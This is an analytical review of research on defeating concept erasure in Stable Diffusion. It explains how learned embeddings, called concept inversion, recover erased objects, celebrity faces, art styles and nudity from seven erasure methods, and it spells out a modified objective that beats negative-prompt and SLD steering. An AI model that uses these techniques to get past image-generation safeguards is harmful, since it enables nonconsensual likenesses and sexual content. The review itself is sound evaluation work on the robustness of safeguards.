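Some later edits lack a shared factor that a single changed input could undo. If a method changes only the value matrices, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* does, a vector that restores the values will generally distort the keys. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply each layer's matrix from the other side, $W^{\text{new}} = PW^{\text{old}}$, with a rotation $P$ that differs from layer to layer. Each rotation is reversible, but a single input can't generally undo 32 different ones. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) proposes a method that also shrinks weights in the self-attention layers, where no change to the text can directly reverse the edit. Exact restoration is therefore possible for UCE and its close relatives, but not for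 closed-form edits in general.

### What the text encoder allows

Even for UCE, the algebra doesn't prove that concept inversion must succeed. The restoring vector is an encoded vector, but concept inversion sets only one word embedding, and the encoded prompt has 77 times as many numbers as that embedding.

The encoder also restricts which vectors can appear at the placeholder's own position. CLIP's text encoder ends with a layer normalisation, which brings every output vector to a similar scale. It therefore cannot produce a vector many times longer than usual, like $(11,-10)$ in the small example. The stronger the edit, the more likely it is that no word embedding can produce the exact solution.

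However, the attack needs only an input that makes the network draw the concept, and many keys and values besides the old ones may do that. Sun, Yu and colleagues halved all the weights in the key and value matrices and saw almost no effect on pictures of a cat, whereas a small rotation of each layer clearly changed the animal. This small demonstration covered one concept, but it suggests that a vector with roughly the right direction can be enough. UCE also leaves in place whatever the network has learned outside its cross-attention layers.

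So the linear analysis can be wrong in two ways. It may find an exact solution that no word embedding can produce, or find none for a concept that can still be recovered. In practice, the text encoder did little to stop concept inversion on UCE. In Pham and colleagues' tests, concept inversion raised the average recovery rate for erased objects from 2.9 to 59.4 percent.

### How much of the space an edit covers

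Methods that train the weights have no factor $M$ to invert, but an experiment can show which inputs they block. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) tested Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the weights, on five concepts. They first ran textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 500 steps per concept and collected the embeddings from steps 300 to 500, all of which produced images of the concept. They then erased one of these embeddings, chosen at random, and the others no longer produced the concept either.

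The erased embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 1.0 with the others, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. When Nguyen and colleagues reran textual inversion on the erased model, they recovered the concept by step 300. The new embeddings had a similarity of 0.3 to 0.4 with the old ones. The erasure had apparently blocked embeddings near the erased one but not those in other regions of the space.

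Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the cycle of erasing and relearning, collected an embedding from each round, and erased several of them together with the final stage of STEREO, a defence against concept inversion. The attack still succeeded in 85.32 percent of cases after they erased two embeddings, but in only 3.21 percent after they erased three. They conclude that a concept occupies a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few vectors, and that an erasure must cover enough of it. The evidence is only suggestive. They call the first experiment a toy experiment, and they used the same few concepts to set the similarity threshold of 0.6, above which they expect an embedding to disappear along with the erased ones. The attack's failure after three embeddings also doesn't settle whether the network lost the concept or the search just failed to find an embedding that still produces it.

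The small matrix example shows why a developer can't just keep erasing. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) also uses textual inversion to find vectors that bring a concept back. Its method, PARSE, adds the resulting directions to the set it removes from the value vectors. Before adding a direction, PARSE subtracts everything that overlaps with the concepts it has to preserve, and it skips the direction if too little remains. In the matrix example, the outputs of the two preserved inputs already span the whole output plane, so nothing would remain after the subtraction. PARSE would skip the direction, and the concept would stay reachable.

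### Erasure as a filter on the input

Pham and colleagues suspected from the start that erasure methods might be filtering inputs in some way. A method that intercepts the target concept's name and related wording can pass its developers' tests with typed prompts even though the model can still draw the concept. Pham and colleagues inferred from their attacks that the concepts persist, "albeit remapped to new embeddings". They left the question of why such different methods all behave like filters to future work.

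For UCE, the hypothesis follows from the algebra. Since $W^{\text{new}}c = W^{\text{old}}(Mc)$, the edited model produces the same output from the encoded vector $c$ as the original model would from $Mc$. The edited model is therefore equivalent to the original with a linear filter in front of its cross-attention layers, although the filter is built into the weights. When $M$ has an inverse, the filter discards no information about the text. The hypothesis is also true, almost by definition, of methods that steer sampling, since they don't change the weights.

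*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without using text. For erased models, including ESD, it finds starting latents from which the models reproduce given images of the erased concept. For many methods, these latents are about as plausible as those the original model needs. The paper suggests that some models had erased the concept only through "a text proxy". But a latent is more than 20 times as large as a learned embedding and can carry far more of the picture itself, so recovering a picture this way is weaker evidence that it came from the weights.

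Attempts to prove in general that erased concepts can be recovered assume too much. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LURE* that changes to the text input, the weights or the latents can each bring a concept back, but their recovery theorem covers only changes to the weights, and concept inversion leaves the weights fixed. The theorem also requires certain matrices of second derivatives to be invertible, which the smoothness they assume for the network does not guarantee. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that adding noise during sampling can recover an erased concept. The proof assumes that the erased model's predictions still contain a weak signal of the concept for some latents, so it can't show that erasure leaves such a signal behind.

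The filter account therefore remains a hypothesis for ESD, Selective Amnesia and the other methods that retrain weights. Their training objectives, like UCE's, constrain the model's response to particular texts, which gives a reason to expect that other inputs can still produce the concept. But training can change each layer differently, and no formula connects the new weights to the old ones, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the concept survives.

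## Attacks on methods that retrain the weights

In 2023, Pham and colleagues ran such experiments on seven erasure methods, to their knowledge all those published for Stable Diffusion by 19 September. Five of the seven change the model's weights. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights with a formula, while Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Ablating Concepts, Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not continue the model's training. The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results cover the earliest erasure methods on an early model.

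### How the experiments measured recovery

Pham and colleagues tested the erasure of four kinds of concept: objects, people, artistic styles and nudity. They used erased models released by each method's developers where these existed, and otherwise trained their own with the developers' public code. They then generated images from each erased model with ordinary prompts and again with the learned embedding.

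The objects were the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection with easily recognisable things such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. Each model generated 500 images per class, and ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled them. An image counted only if the classifier's first choice was the erased object. The classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, so correct guesses by chance add almost nothing to the score.

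The tests on people used 500 images each for Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, and GIPHY's open-source celebrity detector checked whether an image showed them. For nudity, the models generated images from the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, and the detector NudeNet counted exposed body parts.

Fifty people judged the styles, giving 96 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and one other image, and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that it had the same style. In the earlier study of ESD, Gandikota and colleagues had instead asked whether the same artist had made the image.

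The ceiling for these scores is the original model's own score, which is below 100 percent. The classifier recognised the requested object in 77.9 percent of the original model's images, and the celebrity detector recognised the two actors in 90.9 percent. The classifier recognised cassette players in only 6.4 percent of the original model's images of them, so that class is almost useless for measuring erasure or recovery.

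### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD to make an image $x$ less probable the better it fits the target concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ for the weights in training. The denominator contains the probability that the image fits the concept's name $c$, and the exponent $\eta$ sets how strongly a good fit counts against the image. Bayes' rule turns $P(c|x)$ into $P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and replacing each gradient with the corresponding noise prediction then gives the update rule:

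$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference in brackets, but ESD subtracts it. In each training step, the edited model partly denoises a latent with the concept's name as its prompt. The frozen original model then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the name and without it. ESD combines the two predictions as in the formula and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the edited model's prediction for the name closer to the result. ESD needs only the concept's name because the original model supplies everything else used in training.

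Guidance makes the edit stronger. Suppose that the edited model matches its training target exactly and that its prediction without a prompt hasn't changed. If $d$ is the difference in brackets, the name now shifts the prediction by $-\eta d$, and sampling with guidance scale $\alpha$ uses

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \alpha\eta\, d$$

where the original model would use $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) + \alpha d$. At $\eta = 1$ and the usual scale of 7.5, typing the name pushes every denoising step away from the concept as hard as it used to push towards it.

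Larger values of $\eta$ erase more of the concept but also do more damage to other images. At $\eta = 1$, Gandikota and colleagues removed 83 percent of nudity cases, and classification accuracy on pictures of objects fell by 7 percent. At $\eta = 10$, they removed 92 percent, and accuracy fell by 34 percent.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artistic styles, because it mostly affects prompts that name the artist. ESD-u trains all the other layers and suits nudity and objects, which a picture can contain even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Pham and colleagues attacked ESD-x models for styles and ESD-u models for everything else.

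A new embedding can recover a concept erased with ESD-x because the update rule specifies the response only to the concept's name, and a different vector produces different keys and values in the edited layers. ESD-x leaves the rest of the network, including the self-attention layers, unchanged.

ESD-u is harder to explain, because the layers it trains process every image whatever the prompt. A likely reason is that the edited model generates the training latents from the concept's name, so they show less of the concept as the erasure takes hold. The layers are then rarely trained to suppress the concept in a partly denoised image that clearly contains it. A learned embedding that steers the first denoising steps towards the concept produces such images. This is an inference from the training procedure, and the 2023 experiments did not test it separately.

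### Ablating Concepts

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model to respond to the target concept as it responds to a broader anchor concept. "Grumpy Cat" comes to mean any cat, and "in the style of Van Gogh" any painting. If $c$ is a prompt with the target and $c^*$ the same prompt with the anchor, as in the formula for UCE, the loss is

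$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\big\|\,\text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,\big\|\,\right]$$

The factor $w_t$ weights the denoising steps. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the optimiser to treat the anchor prediction as fixed, so that only the response to the target moves. The latent $z_t$ comes from an image of the anchor. (Pham and colleagues print the formula with the two roles exchanged, which would train the anchor to imitate the target.)

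For Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. They also trained the model on the cat images with their original captions, because the edit could otherwise damage the model's handling of the word "cat", which is part of the target's name. A variant skips the comparison of predictions and trains the model directly on anchor images with target captions. It learned more slowly and preserved related concepts less well, so Kumari and colleagues used the loss above in most of their experiments.

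"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" compares three options: training the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the whole denoising network, or only the word embeddings in the text encoder. The model with edited word embeddings stopped generating Grumpy Cat, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the cat back. The model with edited cross-attention layers was more robust to such mistakes.

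After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the model could still generate *The Starry Night* when the prompt included the painting's title, until they erased the title as well. When they computed the loss on images of the target instead of the anchor, the model also stopped reproducing famous paintings, but this version did worse on objects such as Grumpy Cat. The comparison supports the explanation for ESD-u that training on anchor images leaves the network's handling of partly denoised target images largely unchanged, so an embedding that leads the model to such an image can still produce the target.

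Kumari and colleagues claim less for Ablating Concepts than the developers of ESD claim for their method. They acknowledge that a user with the weights can reintroduce the concept, and they cite textual inversion as one way to do so. They also do not rule out that someone without the weights could find a prompt that works. Concept inversion therefore contradicts the published claims for ESD, but it confirms a limitation of Ablating Concepts that Kumari and colleagues acknowledge.

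### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, start from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They reverse the usual aim and want the network to lose one ability on purpose. Their method maximises

$$J(\theta) = S(\theta) + R(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$S(\theta)$ is the average of $\log p_\theta(x|c)$ over substitute images $x$ that the developer chooses, so it rewards the model for producing them when the prompt contains the target concept $c$. $R(\theta)$ is the corresponding average for the concepts to remember, over images that the model generated before the training began. The last term penalises changes to the weights. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the $i$-th weight affects the model's output, so the penalty is larger for weights that matter more.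 $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a diffusion model, so Heng and Soh replace them with a lower bound, which in practice means training with the denoising loss.

Heng and Soh tried to lower the probability of the target's images directly in a small generator of handwritten digits, but the model neither forgot the digit 0 nor kept drawing the others well. This training pushes down a lower bound on the probability, which doesn't necessarily push down the probability itself. For training with substitutes, they prove that if the original model fits its data perfectly and the new training reaches its optimum, the average log-probability of the concept's images given $c$ cannot rise. It falls further the more the substitutes differ from the concept. With random pixels as substitutes, the probability a classifier assigned to 0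 for the small model's "0" images dropped from 96.7 to 5.8 percent.

Heng and Soh's theorem covers $p_\theta(x|c)$ only for the texts used in training. A learned embedding is not one of those texts, so recovering an erased concept with it does not contradict the theorem.

In Stable Diffusion, Selective Amnesia replaced two actors, one of them Brad Pitt, with middle-aged men and women or with clowns, and replaced nudity with clothed people. It retrained the denoising network to erase the actors, but only the layers outside cross-attention to erase nudity. Erasure lowered the GIPHY detector's average confidence that a face was Brad Pitt's from 0.61 to 0.08. ESD lowered it further, to 0.02, but about a third of its images contained no detectable face, compared with 6 percent for Selective Amnesia. A low detector score can therefore mean that a model no longer draws people properly.

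Heng and Soh concede that their method removes nudity less thoroughly than ESD does. The remaining cases of nudity came mostly from prompts that didn't mention it but named artistic styles or figures associated with it. Pham and colleagues reused the developers' scripts for the actors and for nudity. They chose pictures of kangaroos as substitutes for objects and photorealistic images for styles.

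### Forget-Me-Not

Forget-Me-Not works on the attention maps, the weights that determine how much each image location draws on each position in the prompt. As Pham and colleagues describe it, the program adds noise to a reference image, runs the network on it with a prompt that names the concept, and collects all the cross-attention maps. It then lowers

$$L = \sum_{a \in A_t} \big\|a^{[n]}\big\|^2$$

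where $A_t$ is the set of maps at step $t$, and $a^{[n]}$ is the part of a map that belongs to position $n$, where the concept's name stands. The smaller these values become, the less the image draws on the name. Since the weights at each location add up to one, the attention that the name loses goes to other positions in the prompt.

The loss reduces how much attention the name receives but does not target the network's ability to turn that attention into a picture. A placeholder with a different embedding has a different key, and the search can find an embedding whose key still gets a strong response from the image locations. Unlike the losses in Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia, this one has no term that protects other concepts, so training for too long can easily damage the model.

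The results for this method need some caution, because the models that Pham and colleagues attacked may differ from those its developers would have produced. The developers had published scripts only for erasing people, and no training details, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until the erasure seemed to work. They trained for only five steps to remove a style, but for 100 passes over the data to remove an object. Their paper is also inconsistent about the reference images. The procedure calls for images of the concept to be forgotten, but the settings list replacements, such as kangaroos for the object classes.

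### Objects return in about half of the images

The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier or the celebrity detector found the target concept. "Erased" results use an ordinary prompt with the concept's name, and "attacked" results use a prompt with the learned embedding.

| Model | Objects, erased | Objects, attacked | People, erased | People, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
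| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |

The original model reached 77.9 percent for objects and 90.9 percent for people. All five methods worked against typed names. The 0.04 percent for Ablating Concepts is two images out of 5,000. Concept inversion raised the average for objects across the five methods from 3.5 to 50.0 percent, nearly two thirds of the original model's rate. Pham and colleagues conclude that concept inversion can "fully" circumvent every method they tested, but for objects the recovery was incomplete for all five.

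Before the attack, ESD did better in these tests than in its developers' own. Gandikota and colleagues had measured 12.6 percent for erased objects and 54.2 percent for churches, while Pham and colleagues measured 0.2 percent and 0.8 percent. The reason for the gap is unclear, since both groups trained ESD-u on the same ten classes and used the same type of classifier, and Pham and colleagues report following the developers' suggested settings. The lower figures do rule out the objection that the attack succeeded because Pham and colleagues had erased the objects poorly.

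The averages also conceal large differences between the classes:

| Object | Original model | ESD, attacked | UCE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 64.0 | 43.6 |
| Church | 79.6 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6 | 48.2 | 69.6 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 81.6 | 99.4 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 57.0 | 89.6 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
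| Golf ball | 96.2 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 59.7 | 20.6 |

Churches and parachutes came back at close to the original model's rate, or slightly above it. Golf balls came back in fewer than a third of the images from either model. The algebra of UCE's edit shows that the altered matrices normally still contain all the information they held before. The attack therefore probably recovered golf balls in only 18.6 percent of UCE's images because of the search, or the limits of a single word embedding, and not because the weights had lost the concept. A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a concept is gone.

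Weng and colleagues later reported rates for each class too. In their test with slightly noisy example images, recovery from ESD and UCE was above 50 percent for classes including birds and trucks.

### Faces and painting styles

Concept inversion recovered people more reliably than objects from four of the five models, and about as well from ESD. For Ablating Concepts the gap was more than 30 points. Individual results for people ranged from 41.2 percent for Angelina Jolie in Forget-Me-Not to 79.6 percent for the same actor in Ablating Concepts. The attack used 5,000 steps for people instead of 1,000. The test covered only two very famous actors, so it doesn't show how well the attack would recover a person who appears in only a few of the model's training images.

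Pham and colleagues report an average recovery rate for people of 67.13 percent "across all methods", but the average over all seven methods in their table is about 65.6 percent. The higher number is the mean for the four methods covered in the paper's main text (ESD, UCE, and the steering methods Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion). The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

In a press statement from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where the research took place, Chinmay Hegde, the senior member of the team, said it was very unlikely that Brad Pitt could ever successfully ask for a modern AI model to forget his appearance. The experiments support this for the methods of 2023 and for users who have the weights, since Pitt's face returned in 52.8 to 73.6 percent of the images from the five models. They cover only those methods, so they don't support his broader claim that removing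 any one concept from such a model is virtually impossible.

For artistic styles, the average rating rose from 1.31 with typed names to 3.7 with learned embeddings across all seven methods. The ratings for three of the methods that retrain the weights were close together:

| Model | Rating, erased | Rating, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 1.47 | 3.84 |
| Selective Amnesia | 1.12 | 3.55 |
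| Forget-Me-Not | 1.43 | 3.66 |

For ESD, UCE and the two steering methods, images from the attack scored even higher than images from the original model. Participants compared the images with real works by the same artist, which gave the attack an advantage because it had fitted an embedding to six of the artist's pictures, while the original model received only the artist's name. The higher scores therefore don't mean that erasure improved the model's command of a style. The ratings are good evidence that an attacker can get convincing imitations from the erased models, but they can't show how much of the resemblance came from the weights rather than the fitting.

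Pham and colleagues also tested whether the learned embeddings can be used in prompts like ordinary words. They generated images of each recovered concept on its own and in various new scenes, and scored them with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches another image or a text. The erased models scored about as well as the original model on both tests. An attacker can therefore use the recovered style or object in scenes of their choice, as users of Gal and colleagues' method could with their own mugs and teapots.

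### Nudity counts above those of the original model

The results for nudity look the most dramatic. On the I2P benchmark, the original model averaged 99.75 exposed body parts. The seven erased models averaged 26.21 without the attack and 170.93 with it.

These averages seem to be per category of body part. Pham and colleagues' charts show eight categories, and eight times 99.75 is 798, close to the 796 that Gandikota and colleagues counted for the same model and prompts. If the averages are per category, NudeNet made 798 detections in the 4,703 images from the original model, about 210 in those from an average erased model, and about 1,370 after the attack.

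An erased model can produce more nudity than the original because the two received different prompts. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity, and for those the original model produced it only when something else in the prompt suggested it. Pham and colleagues put the learned placeholder in front of all 4,703 prompts, which added a request for nudity to each. The position also matters because a placeholder near the start can influence almost the whole encoded prompt, and guidance then amplifies its effect.

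An erased model that has kept only part of its original ability can therefore outscore an original model that was not asked for nudity. A fair comparison would add an equally direct request to the start of the same prompts for the original model, and the erased models might well score lower than that. The count of 170.93 does show that most of the erased models can still produce nudity, because the same models produced far less with ordinary prompts.

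The three methods for which Pham and colleagues give separate averages differ enormously:

| Model | Count, erased | Count, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 12.5 | 252.63 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.88 | 52.13 |
| Selective Amnesia | 2.5 | 5 |

Under attack, Ablating Concepts produced about two and a half times as many detections as the original model did without the attack. Forget-Me-Not reached about half of the original model's count. Selective Amnesia's count hardly changed. If the averages are per category, the attack raised its total from 20 detections to 40 in 4,703 images. Heng and Soh note that NudeNet's default threshold produces some false positives, so some of these few detections may not be nudity.

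Pham and colleagues report that concept inversion was not effective in recovering nudity from Selective Amnesia, which contradicts NYU Tandon's statement that the attack could reconstruct "virtually any unsafe imagery" the original model was capable of producing.

### Where the attack failed

Besides nudity in Selective Amnesia, the attack did poorly on chain saws, churches and English springers in Forget-Me-Not. Pham and colleagues mention a few such cases and attribute them all to the erasure having damaged the model. They found that the models that resisted the attack also produced poor images of unrelated things, some with artefacts and others that didn't match the prompt. They consider such models more robust to the attack but of little practical use.

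The explanation is plausible because concept inversion needs a working generator. A model that can no longer draw a decent dog of any breed can't draw an English springer from any embedding. In that case, the low recovery rate isn't evidence that the method erased the target concept specifically. Damage is more likely because Forget-Me-Not's loss doesn't protect other concepts and Pham and colleagues had to guess its training settings.

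The evidence that some models resist the attack because erasure damaged them consists mainly of sample images. Without a separate measure of utility (how well a model still draws everything else), anyone could dismiss every resistant model as damaged, and no result could count in favour of an erasure method. Gandikota and colleagues had used a suitable measure, the classifier's accuracy on the nine classes they had not erased. ESD-u lowered this accuracy by 15 points, yet the attack still recovered objects from ESD-u models, so moderate damage doesn't protect a concept. Damage could explain the attack's failures only if it was severe, and a table of utility scores next to the recovery rates would have shown whether it was.

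Heng and Soh, who developed Selective Amnesia, found that it removed nudity less completely than ESD and that its images still matched their prompts. In the later experiments, which used their script, it left far less nudity than the average method and visibly harmed unrelated images. The two groups' models apparently behaved differently, and the later one, which resisted attack, may have had more erased than Heng and Soh intended.

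Damage to the model does not explain every weak result. Pham and colleagues did not describe the models from which UCE had erased golf balls and tench as damaged, yet the attack recovered those objects in only about a fifth of the images.

Pham and colleagues interpret the successes and failures in terms of probability. They believe current methods lower $p_\theta(x|y)$, the probability of the concept's images $x$, only for certain inputs $y$. A robust method would have to lower the overall probability $p_\theta(x)$, whatever the input, and nobody can calculate that for a model of this size. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* later drew a similar distinction, between methods that interfere with how a model is guided towards a concept and methods that make the concept itself less likely. Broad damage to the model lowers the probability of the concept and of much else. Pham and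 colleagues suggest adversarial training as a more selective substitute. The developer searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against those too, while preserving its performance on unrelated concepts.

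## Attacks on methods that steer sampling

The other two methods in the 2023 experiments, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), steer sampling by changing the guidance formula. The formulas below all use three noise predictions that the same unedited network makes for the same noisy latent: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without a prompt, $\epsilon_c$ with the user's prompt, and $\epsilon_S$ with the name of the target concept.

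### Negative prompts

Stable Diffusion's users adopted negative prompts to keep unwanted things out of their pictures. Ordinary guidance starts from $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and moves towards the prompt, but a negative prompt puts the unwanted concept at the starting point:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_S + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_S)$$

A developer who wants to erase a concept uses its name as the negative prompt for every image. If the user asks for something else, the formula steers the prediction away from the concept and towards the request. If the user types the concept's name, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_S$ are equal, so the bracket vanishes and leaves $\epsilon_S$, the ordinary prediction for the name at a guidance scale of 1. Negative prompting therefore stops guidance from amplifying the name, but the network still denoises with a caption that names the concept. ESD goes further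 and makes the name steer the image away from the concept.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the usual starting point and subtract a safety term $\gamma_t$ inside the bracket:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma_t), \qquad \gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m \nu_t$$

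The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_S|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_c - \epsilon_S < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ sets where the correction applies, and the safety scale $s_S$ controls how quickly it reaches full strength. (The paper prints a maximum instead of the minimum, but its text describes a factor that can't exceed 1.) The momentum $\nu_t$ starts at zero and is a running average of earlier safety terms, $\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$, so the correction grows where it keeps pointing the same way. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, the sampler builds up momentum without applying the safety term, so that the overall composition can form first.

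Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings. They tested each on the I2P prompts, with a list of twenty terms such as "violence" and "nudity" as the concept to avoid. The last column gives the percentage of images that at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

| Strength | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Memory $\beta_m$ | Flagged images |
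|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9 |

The original model scored 39 percent. Negative prompting scored 18 percent, about the same as Medium. Max scored 9 percent, which is close to the classifiers' false positive rate.

At Max, the threshold excludes almost nothing and $\mu$ is 1 nearly everywhere. Without momentum, the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_S)$, which is negative prompting that starts from the unconditional prediction. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the two methods change images by similar amounts. They prefer their own because it gives finer control and because reserving the negative prompt for safety would take a useful tool away from users.

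### Fitting an embedding against the steering

Plain textual inversion failed against both methods because it fits the embedding to the network's unsteered prediction, and the steering acts only when the sampler draws the image.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters for negative prompts. Let $d = \epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ be the effect of the concept's name, and suppose that the placeholder has $k$ times that effect, so that it leads to the prediction $\epsilon_\varnothing + kd$. With negative prompting, the sampler then uses

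$$\epsilon_\varnothing + \big[1 + \alpha(k-1)\big]\,d$$

At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, an embedding with the same effect as the name ($k = 1$) gives a net push of 1 toward the concept, compared with 7.5 in the original model. An embedding with 80 percent of the effect gives $-0.5$, which pushes the image away from the concept. To restore the full push of 7.5, $k$ must be about 1.87. Textual inversion does not optimize for such an embedding, because its loss penalizes inaccurate noise predictions, including those that exaggerate the concept.

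Pham and colleagues therefore put the steering formula into the objective. With $\epsilon_v$ for the prediction with the placeholder in the caption, their version for negative prompts is

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \big(\epsilon_S + \alpha(\epsilon_v - \epsilon_S)\big)\big\|^2\,\right]$$

The attack learns the placeholder's embedding by minimising the difference between what the sampler would predict for the concept's name with ordinary guidance and what it predicts for the placeholder with the negative prompt applied. The steered result for the placeholder then matches the unsteered result for the name. Unlike the objective for weight-editing methods, this one contains the concept's name, and the example images only supply the noisy latents on which the program compares the two predictions.

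The same idea is harder to apply to SLD, because its safety term at one step depends on those at all earlier steps, and an exact calculation would have to keep the whole history in memory. Pham and colleagues approximate it by picking an example image and a range of timesteps, setting the momentum to zero, and moving through the range at even intervals, updating the safety term and the embedding each time. They used 35 timesteps spanning a range of 90 out of 1,000. A 50-step sampler covers that range in four or five steps, whereas the momentum in real sampling can build up over all 50. They also had to train with one example at a time instead of four, and they found that more GPU memory allowed a better approximation.

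### Recovery from weakly erased models

Pham and colleagues used the same classifiers and prompts as for the weight-editing methods. The table shows the percentage of images in which the classifier found the target, first with the typed name and then with the learned embedding. SLD ran at the Medium setting.

| Target | Original model | Negative Prompt, typed | Negative Prompt, attacked | SLD Medium, typed | SLD Medium, attacked |
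|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 4.0 | 82.8 | 0.8 | 86.6 |
| Church | 79.6 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 20.6 | 72.0 |
| English springer | 93.6 | 27.0 | 90.4 | 24.6 | 96.4 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 62.4 | 99.0 | 17.0 | 97.6 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 39.4 | 84.6 | 19.8 | 94.8 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 18.0 | 79.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 98.8 |
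| Parachute | 96.2 | 32.8 | 77.2 | 52.8 | 95.8 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 27.6 | 72.6 | 20.6 | 75.4 |
| All objects | 77.9 | 28.6 | 76.2 | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Brad Pitt | 90.2 | 43.2 | 71.4 | 4.8 | 71.8 |
| Angelina Jolie | 91.6 | 46.2 | 75.2 | 5.2 | 72.8 |
| Both people | 90.9 | 44.7 | 73.2 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

The final rates for objects are the highest in the study, but the erasure was also the weakest. With a negative prompt in place, typing an actor's name still produced a recognisable face almost half as often as in the original model. The weight-editing methods left at most 10.6 percent of objects and 4.8 percent of people. Pham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all seven methods are effective when the prompt names the concept, which overstates how well Negative Prompt works.

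The Medium setting nearly eliminated the two actors but left golf balls in 60.2 percent of images. The warm-up may be the reason, since its ten unsteered steps are enough to place a large round object in the picture, while a person's identity depends on details that form later. Schramowski and colleagues designed the setting to change such details while keeping the composition, not to remove whole classes of object.

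In their appendix, Pham and colleagues list the parameters for SLD Max as the ones used to train the SLD embeddings, although the table reports SLD Medium. An embedding trained to overcome the stronger correction would overshoot against the weaker one, which may be why the attacked rate for objects (79.5 percent) is slightly above that of the original model.

### The strongest setting

Pham and colleagues call SLD the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent. They recovered concepts under its Weak and Medium settings, and in most cases under Strong, but Max was the most resistant. The evidence for this ranking is sample images of artistic styles, not recovery rates, so it doesn't show how often Max failed.

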